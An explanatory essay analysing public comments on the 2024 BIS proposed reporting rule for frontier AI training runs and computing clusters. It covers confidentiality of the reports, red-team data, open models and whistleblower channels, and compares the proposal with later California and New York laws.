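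The permanence of the AI reports is harder to defend. LawAI, a research institute, pointed out in its analysis of the rule that BIS's earlier surveys had each contributed to a single assessment of an industry. The AI reports would have no end date, and BIS could change its questions as the technology developed. BIS described this as an "ongoing assessment" that would give officials up-to-date information. A court might have accepted that, since an industry that changes every few months is difficult to capture in a single study. But it might also have decided that a permanent duty to answer changing questions was regulation rather than a study.

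The military's need for reliable models does not obviously justify questions about every model a company trains, including those it does not intend to sell to the military. BIS also argued that the defense industry had to prepare for enemies who might use such models. That is reasonable, but it would justify collecting information about almost any dangerous technology.

The Center for AI Policy supported the reports and urged Congress to authorise them explicitly. A statute would have removed most of the doubt about BIS's authority and made the reports harder for a later president to abandon, but it would have required a majority in Congress, which Biden's approach did not need. The center suggested that BIS at least mention critical infrastructure in its explanation, because the act's definition of national defense refers to it.

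### Keeping the reports secret

Supporters and critics agreed that BIS should not collect the reports by ordinary email. SIIA warned against the common practice of encrypting an attachment and emailing the password separately, since a hacker who got into the inbox would find both. It recommended an online portal like the one the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, uses for software companies' security declarations, with the reports stored in an isolated system.

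METR, a model-testing group, suggested in its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) that BIS make email safer by publishing an encryption key for its reporting address. Anyone could use the key to encrypt a message, but only authorised officials could decrypt it, so a hacker who intercepted the message could not read it. The Center for AI Policy preferred an encrypted file-sharing service. Either would have been a clear improvement without requiring BIS to change the substance of the rule.

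All three trade associations also wanted BIS to state that the public could not obtain the reports under the Freedom of Information Act. The reports probably had that protection already, because the Defense Production Act makes survey responses confidential and the Freedom of Information Act exempts information that another statute keeps secret. Still, BIS could easily have added a sentence confirming this.

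#### Who else could see them

The two sides disagreed about how much BIS should collect and share. SIIA wanted it to request only what it needed for national defense, because hackers cannot steal records that BIS does not have. MIRI warned that BIS should not use the sensitivity of the information as a reason for weak oversight. It proposed three levels of secrecy:

| Level | Examples | Who could see it |
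|---|---|---|
| Highest | Secret training methods, the location of model weights, details of cybersecurity | Very few people, under the strictest protection |
| Middle | Results of tests for dangerous abilities | Selected agencies and trusted partners, such as the AI Safety Institute |
| Lower | General information that would do little harm if it leaked | A wider group |

IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* suggested that BIS tag reports by subject so that the right agencies would receive them, and perhaps become a clearing house for safety and security information. On sharing, METR asked only for rules on what BIS could share inside and outside the government.

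MIRI's levels are sensible, but its list of questions would have put a lot of information in the highest one. It wanted companies to describe who could enter their data centers, how they divided secrets among teams, and which employees with access to sensitive information had recently left. These answers would have been almost as useful to a foreign spy as to BIS. BIS could have reduced the danger by asking some companies to state only which security standard they met and inspecting the details on their premises, which the act allows.

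### Questions that companies had not seen

BIS listed four topics its questions had to address, but said the questions "may not be limited to" them. CCIA wanted BIS to write the standard questionnaire through an open consultation and to consult again before changing it. The Center for AI Policy, which is not an industry group, also asked BIS to make clear in the final rule what it would require.

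BIS had not published its January survey with the proposal, but SIIA's comment suggests that it included questions on safeguards, pausing development, outside evaluation and benchmarks. The association wanted companies to be able to explain that many safeguards work best when divided between the model and the products built on it. It said that BIS should not focus on whether a company would "pause" development, and should recognise that outside evaluators do not usually decide whether a model is fit for release. It also discussed the benchmarks that BIS collected.

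SIIA had a point about open-ended answers. If BIS asked only whether outside evaluators had approved a model, a company that used them well but made its own decision would have to answer no. But open-ended answers are harder to compare, and they let a company describe a weak safeguard at length without admitting it is weak. BIS would have needed both fixed questions and room for explanation.

#### Clearer wording on tests and clusters

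METR wanted the regulation itself to list the four dangers, including biological weapons and self-replication, that BIS had mentioned only in its explanation. METR also wanted companies to follow the AI Safety Institute's misuse guidance when testing, which would have restored a connection Biden had made in his order.

BIS had asked companies to describe what they did "to improve performance on these red-team tests". METR also suggested replacing "performance" with "safety", because better performance on a test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon means the model is more dangerous.

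METR also listed tests that BIS could ask about, including a benchmark of 40 professional-level hacking challenges, experiments comparing people who plan a biological attack with and without a model's help, and a survey of how much a company's staff expected AI progress to speed up. SIIA warned that benchmarks are imperfect, that developers can train models to do well on them, and that the popular ones keep changing. METR expected better tests to replace those on its list. Both groups therefore had reason to want particular benchmarks named in the questionnaire, where BIS could easily change them, rather than in the regulation.

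MIRI noticed that all four of BIS's topics concerned models and none specifically concerned computing clusters, even though Biden had ordered companies to report where their clusters were and how powerful they were. BIS could still have asked about clusters because its list was open-ended, but MIRI proposed a fifth topic that would have made the duty to report them explicit. MIRI also wanted to know how quickly an operator could shut a cluster down. It cited a fire at a French data center where cutting off the electricity took three hours.

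#### Averages and raw data

Chaudhry wanted companies to submit the raw data from red-team tests, including results they had dismissed as anomalies. A model that refuses 999 of 1,000 requests for help with a pathogen looks safe on average, but a correct answer to the remaining request may be all an attacker needs. Chaudhry also asked for anonymous profiles of the testers, showing their expertise and any financial connection to the company, because testers who know little biology can give false reassurance.

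The profiles would be short and easy to supply, but one set of tests can produce thousands of pages of raw data. SIIA had warned that too much information would make the reports less valuable to BIS, and CCIA doubted that the agency could review so much every quarter. Chaudhry suggested that companies that could not share the raw data report the range and distribution of the results instead. This would reveal the single dangerous answer in the example without sending BIS all 1,000 answers.

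### Start-ups and open models

SIIA worried that the reports would burden start-ups. BIS had already said that all the companies it expected to cover were well-resourced. Encode Justice supported the rule partly because it left out small organisations.

The cost of reaching the threshold supports BIS's position. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take 101,000 H100 chips about 29 days. If each chip cost $2 an hour, the run would cost about $140 million. A company that can spend that much on one run can afford to report by email, even if it is only a year old. But chips improve and prices fall, so a fixed threshold would eventually reach smaller companies.

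The Center for Data Innovation made a stronger argument. It feared that reporting duties would discourage people from joining open-source projects. BIS planned to ask who owned and possessed a model's weights and how they protected them, but some open models have many contributors in several countries and no obvious owner. BIS had defined a company to include "any other organized group of persons", so the rule could have covered an informal project.

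Somebody has to supply the computers for a run of 10²⁶ operations, though, and that organisation would usually be easy to identify. A volunteer who later adapted the model on a small cluster would not have to report, because the volunteer's own training would be far below the threshold. The questions about weights are more difficult, because once a developer publishes the weights, anyone may possess a copy and nobody can protect every copy. BIS could have solved this by letting the developer answer that the weights were public and skip the questions about protecting them. The center asked for adjustments of this kind but did not specify them.

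### Requests to widen the rule

BIS would have depended on companies to report honestly, so two supporters suggested ways for it to hear from other people. Chaudhry proposed a confidential channel for employees who thought their company's report was mislading or who had found something urgent. IAPS wanted a voluntary channel for both employees and outsiders. This was one of the best suggestions in the docket, because an employee may know about a dangerous result that the company left out. But a channel is of limited use if people fear losing their jobs, and neither BIS's proposal nor its existing survey regulations protected them from retaliation.

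MIRI wanted companies to report recent security incidents and near misses, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access. This would have fit easily among BIS's questions on cybersecurity.

Chaudhry's other proposals would have greatly expanded the rule. He wanted a registry of large collections of advanced chips in the United States, with each chip listed individually. Chip makers would report large sales and identify the buyers, and cloud companies would check their American customers as well as foreign ones. Later, BIS would develop standards for built-in chip features that could confirm the chips' location and perhaps how they were being used.

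BIS had no independent way to find companies that failed to report. A registry would have let it compare sales records with the companies' notices. But it would also have made the legal problem worse, because the more BIS tracked ordinary purchases and customers, the less its work would have resembled a study of the defense industry. Supporters who asked for these additions were unintentionally strengthening the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's case.

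### No final rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not appear to have issued a final rule. FR Tracker's page on the bureau's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) listed no matching final rule in February 2026, though the site had not finished processing the entry. The federal regulations are better evidence, because in July 2026 they still did not contain section 702.7, where BIS had planned to put the reporting duty.

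There is also no clear record that Commerce formally withdrew the proposal. Commerce may have removed it from the Unified Agenda, where it would be listed as RIN 0694-AJ55, or simply stopped working on it. Either way, companies do not have to comply with a proposed rule.

Trump's revocation of Biden's order is the most likely reason BIS never finalized the reporting rule. BIS had written the rule to carry out that order and had cited it as part of the rule's legal authority. BIS could have started again under the Defense Production Act alone, but it would have had to explain why the new administration wanted a reporting requirement that its president had just abandoned.

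In its comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, METR again recommended that the government prepare to require reports of training runs and deployments above some scale. It was more cautious than it had been in supporting the 2024 rule, presenting the requirement as something to consider if circumstances called for it.

### Who has to report in late 2026

No general federal duty to report large training runs or computing clusters appears to have replaced the proposal. In September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so it gives the government no legal right to the information BIS had wanted.

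The states impose the compulsory duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, enacted in 2025, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations but settles several of the 2024 disputes differently.

| Dispute | BIS's proposal | California's law |
|---|---|---|
| Does fine-tuning count? | Unclear whether it belongs to the same training run | Yes, the developer adds it to the original training |
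| How are smaller companies treated? | No test based on revenue | The heaviest duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| When must a company report? | Every quarter | Within 15 days of a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger |
| Can employees raise concerns? | No separate channel | Protection against retaliation, and an anonymous internal channel at large developers |
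| Who sees the information? | The government, in confidence | The public sees safety frameworks and reports on new models, while incident reports go to the state |

Large developers must also send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule, a compromise the trade associations might have welcomed in 2024.

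New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, which is closer to what the safety groups wanted from BIS.

State legislatures passed these laws, so the argument over the Defense Production Act does not affect them. The objection to computing thresholds still applies, because an efficient model trained with 10²⁵ operations falls outside California's law, as it would have fallen outside the BIS rule. California also does not require companies to announce training runs in advance or report their computing clusters, so it can learn about a dangerous model only after the developer has started to use, release or lose control of it.
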